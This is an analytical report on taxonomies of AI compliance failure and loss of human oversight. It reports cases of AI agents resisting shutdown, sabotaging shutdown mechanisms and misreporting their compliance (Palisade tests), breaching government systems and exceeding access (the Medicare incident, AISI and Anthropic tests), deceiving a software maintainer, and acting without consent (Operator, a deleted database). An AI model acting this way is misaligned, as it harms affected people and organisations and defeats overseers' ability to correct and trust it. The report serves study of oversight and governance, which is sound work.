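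## Defining compliance failure

**Compliance failure** occurs when a developer, deployer or user does not follow the rules or safeguards that apply to it. Suppose a pharmacy has a written rule that its chatbot must pass every dosage question to a pharmacist, and a manager switches that step off on busy Saturdays. This is a compliance failure even if the chatbot answers every question correctly. If the pharmacy had no such rule and no law required one, a dangerous answer would still be a hazard but not a compliance failure. A reviewer therefore has to find the rule first, and much of the disagreement about this category is over which rules count.

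### Why enforcement weakens as access widens

Brammer points out that laws, technical safeguards and checks on AI work only if developers and users follow them, and either group may fail to. The risk of noncompliance is low while a model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can enforce the rules itself. It rises to medium for models that approved users can download, medium-high for models that anyone can download, and high for fully open ones.

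A developer cannot recall model weights it has released. It can cut off access to a model on its own servers, but downloaded weights work without any further contact with the developer. Removing the weights from the developer's website does not disable existing copies, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on.

Requiring users to register before downloading a model gives the developer a list of names and a set of agreed terms. If a user breaks those terms, the developer can close the account or perhaps sue, but neither deletes the user's copy of the model. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, forbade people to use the model to train other models, but Meta has few ways of checking whether someone is doing so on a private computer.

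Brammer's low ratings for closed models depend on the developer enforcing its rules properly. They are reasonable estimates of how easily users can escape those rules, but they are little help in judging how often developers break their own rules.

### Institutional, procedural and performance failures

IST returned to the category a year later. Tkeshelashvili and Saade (2024), in *Navigating AI Compliance*, studied eleven failures, mostly from older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking, because the rules for AI were still new and incomplete. They also interviewed more than 20 experts and held two closed-door discussions. They sorted the failures into three kinds:

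| Kind | What goes wrong | Historical examples | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Leaders do not commit to compliance, set the necessary policies or give anyone the power to carry them out | Lehman Brothers, FTX, Theranos | The owners never put anyone in charge of the chatbot's safety |
| Procedural | The organisation has a policy, but its procedures and training do not match it | Chernobyl, Three Mile Island | Dosage questions must go to a pharmacist, but nobody has shown the staff how to receive them |
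| Performance | An employee does not follow a process, or an automated system does not perform as intended | CrowdStrike, Three Mile Island | The staff know the process, but one of them ignores a question |

The kinds of compliance failure can overlap. Tkeshelashvili and Saade classify the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident as both a procedural and a performance failure, because staff errors, poor design and broken components all contributed to it.

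Each kind of compliance failure needs a different remedy. Retraining the employee who ignored a question will not help if the owners have cut so many pharmacists that nobody has time to answer. IST later published 39 strategies for preventing such failures.

The eleven cases illustrate the three kinds well, but they cannot show how common each one is. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024), Tkeshelashvili says IST chose some cases because they were well documented and familiar, and more recent ones because they could be compared with current technology. All eleven were already notorious, and a study of disasters cannot count other companies that may have had the same weaknesses without a disaster. Three of the cases, including the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, were still under investigation, so Tkeshelashvili and Saade give only possible causes for those.

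The CrowdStrike outage also raises a doubt about the third kind. A faulty update to the company's security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash was clearly a performance failure, because the update did not work as intended, but it is less clear which rule the company broke. An ordinary malfunction is a compliance failure only if a law, standard or policy required the company to prevent it.

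### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how one disaster can involve several kinds of failure. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down when it pitched up too far. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the aircraft for about 20 months.

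Tkeshelashvili and Saade describe four main failures, which their definitions would sort roughly as follows:

1. Boeing did not tell pilots or regulators enough about MCAS and underestimated its effect on safety. This looks institutional, and Tkeshelashvili and Saade use Boeing as an example of a company that put rapid innovation and market dominance ahead of safety.
2. Boeing did not train pilots properly on the new system. This is procedural if Boeing's own policies called for such training, and institutional if its leaders had decided that pilots could do without it.
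3. MCAS had a flawed design. This is a performance failure if "as intended" refers to the purpose of the software, which was to keep the aircraft safe. If the phrase refers to the specification, MCAS may have done exactly what its designers wrote, and the failure was theirs.
4. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, left too much of the safety certification to Boeing. None of the three kinds fits this well, because the weakness was in the oversight of Boeing rather than in Boeing's conduct.

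The third problem is harder with AI models. An engineer can compare MCAS with its specification, but no document lists everything a language model should do in every situation. A reviewer has to infer what the developer intended from its instructions, its published policies and its later statements, though a developer has an obvious reason to deny afterwards that it intended the harm.

### Governance failure and organisational risk

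The FAA's part in the Boeing case is closer to what the MIT AI Risk Repository calls "governance failure" (subdomain 6.5), in which rules or oversight are inadequate or too slow. One way to distinguish this from compliance failure is to ask whether the problem would have been prevented if everyone had followed every existing rule. If so, it was a compliance failure; otherwise, the rules themselves were inadequate.

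Tkeshelashvili and Saade do not separate compliance failure from governance failure. They describe compliance failure as a breakdown between regulators, builders and users. In one of their examples, a regulator understands AI systems too poorly to prevent harm even though builders and users follow the rules. Nobody in that example has failed to comply, so it belongs under governance failure. In another, regulators write such impractical rules that builders ignore them, which is both a governance failure and a compliance failure.

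A regulator can also fail to comply. Tkeshelashvili and Saade say that the US Securities and Exchange Commission did not properly monitor Lehman Brothers or enforce existing regulations before the bank collapsed in 2008. If the law required the commission to act, its inaction was a compliance failure as well as a governance failure.

Hendrycks and colleagues' "organisational risks" overlap with compliance failure too, because a poor safety culture leads to both accidents and broken rules. But either can happen without the other. A laboratory that meets every security standard might still leak a dangerous model through a flaw nobody knew about, which is an organisational risk without a compliance failure. Utah requires businesses to disclose their use of AI to consumers in certain circumstances, with penalties of $2,500 to $5,000 per violation. A pharmacy that broke this rule would have a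 compliance failure even if its chatbot never made a mistake.

Most compliance failures are risk sources by the test used earlier for racing, but some harm people directly, as when a company unlawfully collects their personal data.

### Whether a broken pledge counts

Tkeshelashvili and Saade define compliance failure to include breaches of law, government guidance, international norms, technical standards, voluntary commitments and a company's own policies, even confidential ones. They chose this broad definition because the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI. Under a purely legal definition, a laboratory that broke every public promise it had made about safety testing might have had no compliance failures.

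Norms without legal force can still influence companies. In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate HireVue, whose software assessed job applicants partly by analysing their faces. The group argued that HireVue did not meet the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The principles are not law, but HireVue announced in 2021 that it would stop relying on facial analysis. The bad publicity probably mattered as well.

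A company can avoid breaking promises by making few of them, so a regulator that ranked companies by their number of broken promises would rank one that had promised nothing as the best. A company can also withdraw a promise before breaking it. For instance, Anthropic changed its own rule rather than breaking it when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development.

It is also hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on commitments they made to the Biden administration in 2023. The study divides the commitments into 30 indicators, each copied word for word from the original text. A company scores 1 on an indicator if public documents show that it did what it promised.

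Using the original wording prevents the researchers from inventing stricter promises than the companies made, and dividing the text into narrow criteria makes the scoring less subjective. But the wording is sometimes weak. One indicator is whether a company advances AI safety research, which it could satisfy with very little work. The method also depends on what companies publish. A company that protects its model weights well but keeps the details secret may score no better than one that does nothing. The scores are therefore better evidence of which promises the public can verify than of which ones companies have broken.

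The same problem affects the accord on internal controls and outside auditors that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House in September 2026. NDTV Profit (2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that never appointed an auditor would have a compliance failure by IST's definition but would face no legal penalty.

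A risk register should probably include broken pledges, because they are often the earliest sign that a safeguard is missing. Each entry should name the rule, who wrote it and who can enforce it. A reader could then tell a broken pledge from a broken law, and a proven breach from a lack of public evidence.

### How new laws change what counts

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before then, a developer that ignored its own published framework had mainly broken a promise, but now it may also have broken the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

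SB 53 makes it riskier for a developer to quietly break the promises in its framework. But the developer still writes most of the framework's content, and it can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

The EU sets more of the requirements itself. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that skipped a required assessment in early 2026 failed to comply, although the Commission could not yet fine it. Refusing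 to sign the Code of Practice does not break the law, but the developer must then show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Illinois's audit law addresses the difficulty outsiders have in checking a company's claims. When a law requires an audit, a company that refuses one has failed to comply even if its safety work is excellent. An audit can also reveal confidential evidence that a study of public documents would miss.

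Older laws apply to AI as well, and they have already led to penalties. Tkeshelashvili and Saade describe two examples:

- iTutorGroup, which hired tutors online, settled a US government lawsuit in 2023 over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. It agreed to pay $365,000. The software had rejected more than 200 people, so the settlement came to less than $2,000 for each of them.
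- Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, received fines in Europe estimated at $110 million for breaking data protection law, including by processing personal data unlawfully.

The software at iTutorGroup apparently worked as programmed, so this was not a performance failure in the technical sense. But a company cannot avoid anti-discrimination law by giving the decision to a machine. In a case against the software company Workday, a US judge found nothing in federal anti-discrimination law that distinguishes delegating a decision to software from delegating it to a person.

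### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without all the safeguards in its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and OpenAI expected it to use published statistics.

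Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what happened from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

- **18 June.** The agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare statistics server carry out instructions sent through a public page, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file. It was already the early morning of 19 June in Australia, so some accounts give that date.
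- **11–12 August.** OpenAI's security team found and recorded the breach while reviewing past training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face.
- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed a public address that Services Australia uses for security tip-offs. Nobody there noticed the message until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later.
- **15 September.** Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its server. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

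OpenAI sent the notice 84 days after the breach, but for most of that time it did not know what had happened. It can be blamed most directly for the 30-day delay after its security team found the breach. No patient records appear to have been exposed.

IST's three kinds help to separate the parts of the case:

| Part of the case | Most likely kind | What is disputed or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The agent entered non-public files | Performance | Whether it broke Australian law |
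| OpenAI ran the model without its full safeguards | Institutional or procedural | Whether OpenAI's own rules allowed this |
| OpenAI waited 30 days to tell Australia | Institutional | Whether any rule required faster notice |
| OpenAI used a public mailbox | Procedural | Whether OpenAI had a procedure for telling governments |

The agent's intrusion is the easiest part to classify. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models accessed government websites in ways they were not authorised to. An automated system did not perform as intended. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach accidental, but that makes little difference because IST's definition does not require intent.

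The other Australian websites the models reached are less clear cases. According to OpenAI's account, as reported by IT-Online, agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. Whether they should have had access depends on that agency's policies. The material they downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public, but they had also tried to get around access controls there. A taxonomy that recorded only successful intrusions would omit those attempts, even though they reveal the same problem with the models' behaviour.

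It is harder to say why OpenAI ran the model with fewer safeguards. Developers often need to study a model without all its restrictions, and this can be safe if the model cannot reach other people's computers. If OpenAI's policies required stronger containment but its staff had no procedure for providing it, the failure was procedural. If its leaders had never set such a policy, the failure was institutional. Brammer rates the risk of compliance failure as low for fully closed models like this one, but here the problem arose inside the developer rather than from a user escaping its control.

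The delay in notifying Australia looks institutional because it seems to have been a choice. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon explains that OpenAI wanted to gather more facts before contacting those affected. He told the inquiry that the company had since learned to inform people even when it has only partial information. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI has also introduced immediate notification of affected parties, which suggests that it had no effective rule requiring this before.

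OpenAI's reason for waiting has some merit. Its email of 10 September said that a review had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but its later statement said the model had retrieved credentials. The facts were evidently still uncertain after a month. This uncertainty also supports sending an early warning and correcting it later, since Services Australia could have secured its server in August. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it would notify the authorities within days.

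No law clearly required OpenAI to move faster. Australia had no mandatory reporting system for AI incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, which this breach probably did not involve. A report under SB 53 would also have gone to California, not to the agency whose server was open. The delay may therefore not have been a compliance failure in the strictly legal sense. It was at least partly a governance failure, because a sensible rule was missing.

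Services Australia's systems did not detect the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why the systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). This was an ordinary cybersecurity weakness, so it belongs in the agency's risk register rather than in a list of AI compliance failures.

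Whether the agent's access broke criminal law has not been fully settled. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reported in September that the government was warning of legal consequences. By November, HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* was reporting that the agent had not broken any current law, and that the Australian Federal Police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of an investigation is weak evidence that the access was lawful, since neither the police nor a court had examined the question.

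The Australian government announced in November that it would create an AI safety regulator and mandatory safety standards, with penalties for companies that do not report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that under these recommendations officials would consider reporting deadlines, but companies would have no duty to report. A laboratory that repeated OpenAI's delay the day after the announcement would not have broken a specific reporting rule.

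Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a recommended "failure to prevent" offence that could change how a reviewer sorts such cases. The offence would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The agent's intrusion would still be a performance failure, but OpenAI's legal responsibility would depend on the policies and containment it had in place beforehand.

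## Defining loss of human oversight

**Loss of human oversight** occurs when people no longer check what an AI system does, or can no longer correct it. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers questions about dosage, and a pharmacist has to approve each answer before it is sent. The pharmacy could lose that check because a manager removes the approval step, because the pharmacist is so busy that she approves answers without reading them, or because the chatbot bypasses the step. A customer might get the same wrong answer in all three cases, but the pharmacy would have a different problem to fix in each.

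**Loss of control** is narrower than loss of oversight. It occurs only when a system acts outside its authorised limits and people cannot reliably stop or correct it. The manager who removed the approval step has given up oversight but not control, because she could quickly restore the step or switch off the chatbot. Even a chatbot that bypasses the pharmacist is out of control only if nobody can reliably stop or correct it.

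### What IST put in one category

IST's category "taking the human out of the loop" covers four things. In Brammer's definition, a model might:

- make decisions and act on them without a person verifying them
- strategically deceive users when nobody has told it to
- improve or copy itself
- call other models through their APIs without human oversight

The example for the last item is Gorilla, a version of LLaMA that UC Berkeley researchers adapted to use software tools through APIs. Its developers intended it to do this, whereas deception is behaviour that nobody asked for. Brammer introduces all four items as ways humans might one day lose control of AI. But an office can take the human out of the loop without really losing control, for example by letting an assistant reorder printer paper.

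Brammer rates the risk as low while a model stays on the developer's servers, medium when approved users can download it, medium-high when anyone can, and high when it is fully open. The reasoning is that the developer's design choices mainly determine the risk, and that people with their own copy can undo those choices. The ratings are based on the working group's judgement because, in December 2023, it knew of no study that had found such outcomes.

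The low rating for hosted models is out of date. It made sense for chatbots, when a person would read the answer before acting on it. Hosted agents can now send messages, run programs and spend money, and users can often turn off approval requests without downloading anything.

### Human in, on and out of the loop

People describe the possible arrangements with three phrases:

- **Human in the loop.** The system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. The pharmacist reads each dosage answer before the customer does.
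- **Human on the loop.** The system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The chatbot answers at once, and the pharmacist follows the conversations on a screen.
- **Human out of the loop.** The system decides and acts without a person's approval, and nobody is supervising it at the time. Someone may read the records later.

These phrases describe an arrangement but not how well it works. Leaving people out can be the safest choice, as with a car's airbag, which would be useless if it waited for permission. A person in the loop may achieve nothing if she approves everything.

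Whether supervision on the loop works depends largely on time, because the supervisor needs to notice a mistake and intervene before the action becomes irreversible. If the pharmacist checks the screen every ten minutes, she can cancel a delivery that leaves in the evening, but she can't stop a customer from reading bad advice that arrived nine minutes ago.

### Three routes to lost oversight

IST's four items are easier to use if a reviewer asks how the human check disappeared. There are three main routes:

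1. **People hand over the decision.** They choose to let the system act without approval.
2. **People stay but no longer check effectively.** The review still exists on paper, but the reviewer lacks the time, knowledge or accurate information to find mistakes.
3. **The system escapes correction.** It gets around a limit or resists an attempt to stop it.

Most of IST's items can arise by more than one route:

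| IST's item | People hand over the decision | The check stops working | The system escapes correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified action | A manager removes the approval step | A pharmacist approves answers unread | The chatbot bypasses the approval step |
| Deception | Does not apply | The model hides a mistake from its reviewer | The model hides its behaviour so that nobody corrects it |
| Self-improvement or copying | A laboratory lets a model train its successor unsupervised | Researchers can no longer follow the changes | The model copies itself to a server its operators cannot reach |
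| Systems calling one another | A company sets up agents to work together unattended | The agents exchange more messages than anyone can read | The agents work together to get around their limits |

Deception falls between the second and third routes. If the reviewer could correct the system as soon as she learned the truth, the check has failed but people still have control. If the deception itself prevents anyone from correcting the system, it belongs under escape.

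Sometimes a check disappears without anyone deciding to remove it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that lost an instruction such as "confirm before acting" when software condensed a long conversation to save space, a process called compaction. The user still expects the agent to ask, so the case fits the second route best. Storing the instruction where compaction cannot delete it would help more than telling the user to be more careful.

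### How other definitions divide the subject

MIT's domain taxonomy puts delegating decisions to AI and AI escaping control in separate subdomains. Subdomain 5.2, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI and systems whose decisions reduce people's control over their lives. People may feel powerless or lose the ability to think for themselves, even if the system works perfectly. Subdomain 7.1 covers AI that pursues goals in conflict with those of its designers or users, and may use deception or copy itself to achieve them. The second route has no subdomain of its own, although the pharmacist who approves everything without reading it would fit reasonably well under 5.1, "overreliance and unsafe use".

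Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mostly about the second route. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so supervision on the loop can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

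The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control as the risk of people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Delegating a decision to a model does not meet this definition while people can still take the decision back. It might meet the definition later, for example if a hospital came to depend on a system so heavily that switching it off would endanger patients.

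In February 2026, IST published *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. This definition is much closer to the third route than IST's 2023 category was. Authorising an agent to act alone would not meet it, however little the company checked the agent's work.

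The definition is less clear about what people must be unable to reverse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues refer to reverting outcomes in their summary, but to returning the system to an earlier safe state in their introduction. If an agent sends a confidential file to a stranger, its operator can restore the agent in minutes but can't make the stranger forget the file. The introduction's version seems better, because an operator who can still restore the agent has kept control of it, even if the damage is permanent.

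### Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control

Existing definitions also differ on how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, describe a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite instructions to change nothing. Read literally, the EU Code would count this as loss of control, because the user could not reliably direct the system. The International AI Safety Report would not, because it requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and people regained control easily in this case.

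Stix and colleagues looked for a middle ground in the scenarios that researchers have described. They reviewed 130 works and kept the passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a bad outcome. Forty of these scenarios met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were specific enough for the team to estimate what the outcome would cost. The team matched six of these to published estimates and made rough calculations for the other six.

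The team then placed the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the system from doing more harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. It does not include how hard it is to repair the damage afterwards.

Both axes use economic cost as a substitute measure. Each runs from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for a cost of $550 trillion, on a logarithmic scale:

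score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The boundary between the two lower categories is a score of 62, which corresponds to an event that costs $1.4 billion. The dollar figure comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation.

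| Degree | What it covers | Scenarios, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that is fairly easy to contain, below $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | The most severe and permanent events, such as human extinction | 4 |

The eight bounded scenarios include two engineered pandemics, two disruptions of critical infrastructure and a large war. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, more than 20 times the lower boundary. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations, including the deleted database and other incidents so far, should not count as loss of control, though some could be early warnings of it.

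They also acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure of both severity and persistence. They had no good way to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same figure on both axes. They add that the boundaries are not exact and that extinction may be overrepresented because it is unusually easy to put a price on. They left out the gradual disempowerment of humanity because its outcomes are so uncertain, and this omission excludes much of what the first route could lead to.

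Each scenario's severity score is also its persistence score, so the graph has no place for an event that does little damage but is very hard to stop. Suppose an agent copied itself to thousands of servers, did little damage and resisted every attempt to remove it. It would count as a deviation because the damage was low, even though deviations are supposed to be easy to contain. A safety team should worry much more about that agent than about an accident that did far more damage but ended in a minute.

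The conclusion about small events is also open to doubt. People tend to write scenarios about catastrophes, so the absence of small events among the 12 is only weak evidence that the term excludes them. The EU Code offers a stronger argument for excluding them because it treats loss of control as a systemic risk, a standard that small incidents would rarely meet.

### How often people hand over the decision

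Coding agents provide some of the best data on delegation because many of them ask permission before running a command unless the user turns the requests off. In a study of Claude Code users that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. This can be sensible, since a person who stops reading routine requests may have more attention for unusual ones. However, the figures do not measure how many harmful steps these users missed. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it, so experience may not explain the whole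 increase.

The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73% of their actions appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This suggests that people can undo most of the actions they have delegated to agents so far, although 0.8% still amounts to 8,000 in every million actions. The estimates are uncertain because Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions and could not see every safeguard its customers had added.

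Data on user settings can miss cases where an agent makes a decision that nobody delegated to it. Stix and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. The agent bought the item without asking, and the user found out afterwards. OpenAI had trained Operator to get consent before doing anything irreversible.

People delegate decisions to AI systems mostly to save time and money, and competition makes it harder for a company to hold back. Delegation becomes a failure when the person who hands over a decision doesn't know how often the system gets it wrong, or has no way to take the decision back.

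### Whether human reviewers catch mistakes

Keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person notices errors. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of the permission requests they received. A high approval rate could mean that the agent mostly asked to do reasonable things, or that people had stopped reading the requests. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know which requests should have been denied.

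In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The researchers controlled its suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced radiologists also fell, from 82% to 46%.

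This is strong evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead even a qualified reviewer. However, the study was small and took place in an artificial setting, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a good commercial system would be. The result could therefore overstate or understate the risk in a real clinic, where errors are rarer and radiologists might be even less alert to them.

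A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do well when the person was better at the task than the AI, and badly when the AI was better. Human review may therefore become less useful as systems improve, because the reviewer will be wrong more often when the two disagree.

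Watching a system that usually works is also tedious. The car in the Uber crash had an operator behind the wheel whose job was to take over in an emergency, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. With the emergency braking off, the company was relying on one person to stay alert for hours when there was usually nothing to do.

The system can make review harder. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which some models claimed to have complied with an instruction while describing steps they had taken against it. A reviewer who read only the claim would have approved the work. This is a good reason to check a record of the system's actions as well as its own account.

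### Systems that went beyond their limits

The same experiments provide some evidence for the third route. Palisade gave models a series of tasks in a sealed-off computer and tested whether they would let the computer shut down before they had finished. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage less common but did not eliminate it for every model.

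That improvement suggests that the problem was partly a conflict between the instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. The remaining cases are more worrying because the instructions no longer conflicted. None of this was a full loss of control, since the researchers could still stop the computer in other ways.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 affected people outside the laboratory. According to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*, the institute ran one cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

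In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who read the code and rejected it. Agents also contacted other people, tried to influence other AI systems, and left messages that later agents found and used. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

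AISI tested the agents under unusually permissive conditions. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) points out that the testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the agents did not break out of a secure environment. AISI wanted to learn what the models could do for an attacker who had got past those safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that nobody had specifically told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. The tasks were also nearly impossible, which may have encouraged the agents to try unusual methods.

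The 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, are good evidence that these models can carry out a sustained deception that nobody requested, but the rate is not an estimate of how often they misbehave in ordinary use. AISI could not say how far the agents, in their reasoning, treated the targets as real rather than as part of a fictional test. It believed the incident had caused no real-world harm.

By the definitions above, the agents went beyond their task, but AISI did not lose control of them, because it could stop them once it noticed. The incident was a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues. The first two routes also contributed, since the testers had chosen to give the agents wide access and did not monitor the runs live. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made changes to access, monitoring and test design. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating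 dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of its testing could resume.

Anthropic had a related problem in tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. It reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the internet through a configuration error and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. As Help Net Security reports, the models did not all respond in the same way to signs that the targets were real:

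- Opus 4.7 identified the systems as real and carried on.
- Mythos 5 at first concluded that it was on the live internet, then reasoned its way back to the view that it was in a simulation.
- An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a very low rate, but in most runs the models presumably had no route to the internet, so the rate among those that did could be much higher. The differences between the models also matter for classification. Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a system exceeding its limits, while Mythos 5 acted on a false belief that Anthropic's own instructions had encouraged by saying there was no internet access. Better containment would have prevented both incidents, but only the Opus 4.7 incident clearly calls for changing how a model behaves once it has recognised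 a real target.

### One label for two different problems

One objection to IST's category is that it covers both delegation that people chose and escape that nobody wanted. A regulator that learned of 100 cases of "taking the human out of the loop" would not know how to respond. Delegation might call for rules on which decisions need a person, and enough trained staff to make them. Those rules would do little against a system that can bypass them, so escape might call for stronger containment and research into why models resist correction. Stronger containment, however, would not stop a manager from letting a chatbot work unattended.

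In later IST work, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish loss of control *to* AI, in which people gradually surrender decisions, from loss of control *of* AI, in which a system gets past its safeguards. They cite a similar distinction by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio between "passive" loss of control, in which people stop overseeing a system meaningfully, and "active" loss of control, in which the system undermines their control. But their own definition requires a system to diverge from its authorised constraints, so it excludes most passive loss of control.

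There is a reasonable case for keeping the two problems together. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare them with the history of the Soviet Union, where people gave up control to a political system that later behaved in ways none of its creators controlled. AI could follow the same path, because an agent trusted with passwords and money can do far more damage if it later exceeds its limits. Some measures also help with both. For example, an agent that can reach only what its task requires has less power to misuse, whether or not anyone is watching it.

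These connections are a reason to list the routes next to each other, but not to merge them. A taxonomy could give each route its own entry under a parent heading such as "lost oversight" and reserve "loss of control" for cases in which people cannot reliably stop or correct the system. The second route needs its own entry because its remedies differ from those for the other routes. Reviewers may need more time, better information or fewer trivial requests, and neither a ban on delegation nor a stronger sandbox would provide these.

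Not all newer taxonomies separate them. Li and colleagues' category for autonomy and control includes agents that are too opaque for people to monitor, agents that copy themselves and agents that resist shutdown. They put irreversible actions taken without confirmation in another category, tool misuse, when the actions result from a mistake in carrying out a reasonable plan. Operator's unrequested purchase would probably go there. If Operator had skipped the confirmation to avoid being stopped, the purchase would be a control risk.

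Li and colleagues handle such overlaps by classifying harms by root cause rather than by what the agent visibly did. This points to the right remedy when the cause is known, but often it is not, as AISI's uncertainty about its agents shows. A reviewer can usually establish more quickly whether a person removed the check, whether it was still in place, and whether the system did something to get around it. The reviewer can use these facts to record the route and mark the system's reasons as unknown until someone investigates them.

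## Checking that the categories work

A regulator that collects reports of "loss of human oversight" needs the people who file them to mean the same thing by it. The maker of a taxonomy can check this in advance by sorting a sample of cases. It makes sense to run four tests, in this order:

1. **Coverage.** Does every case fit somewhere?
2. **Overlap.** Does each case fit in only one place, if the sorting rule demands that?
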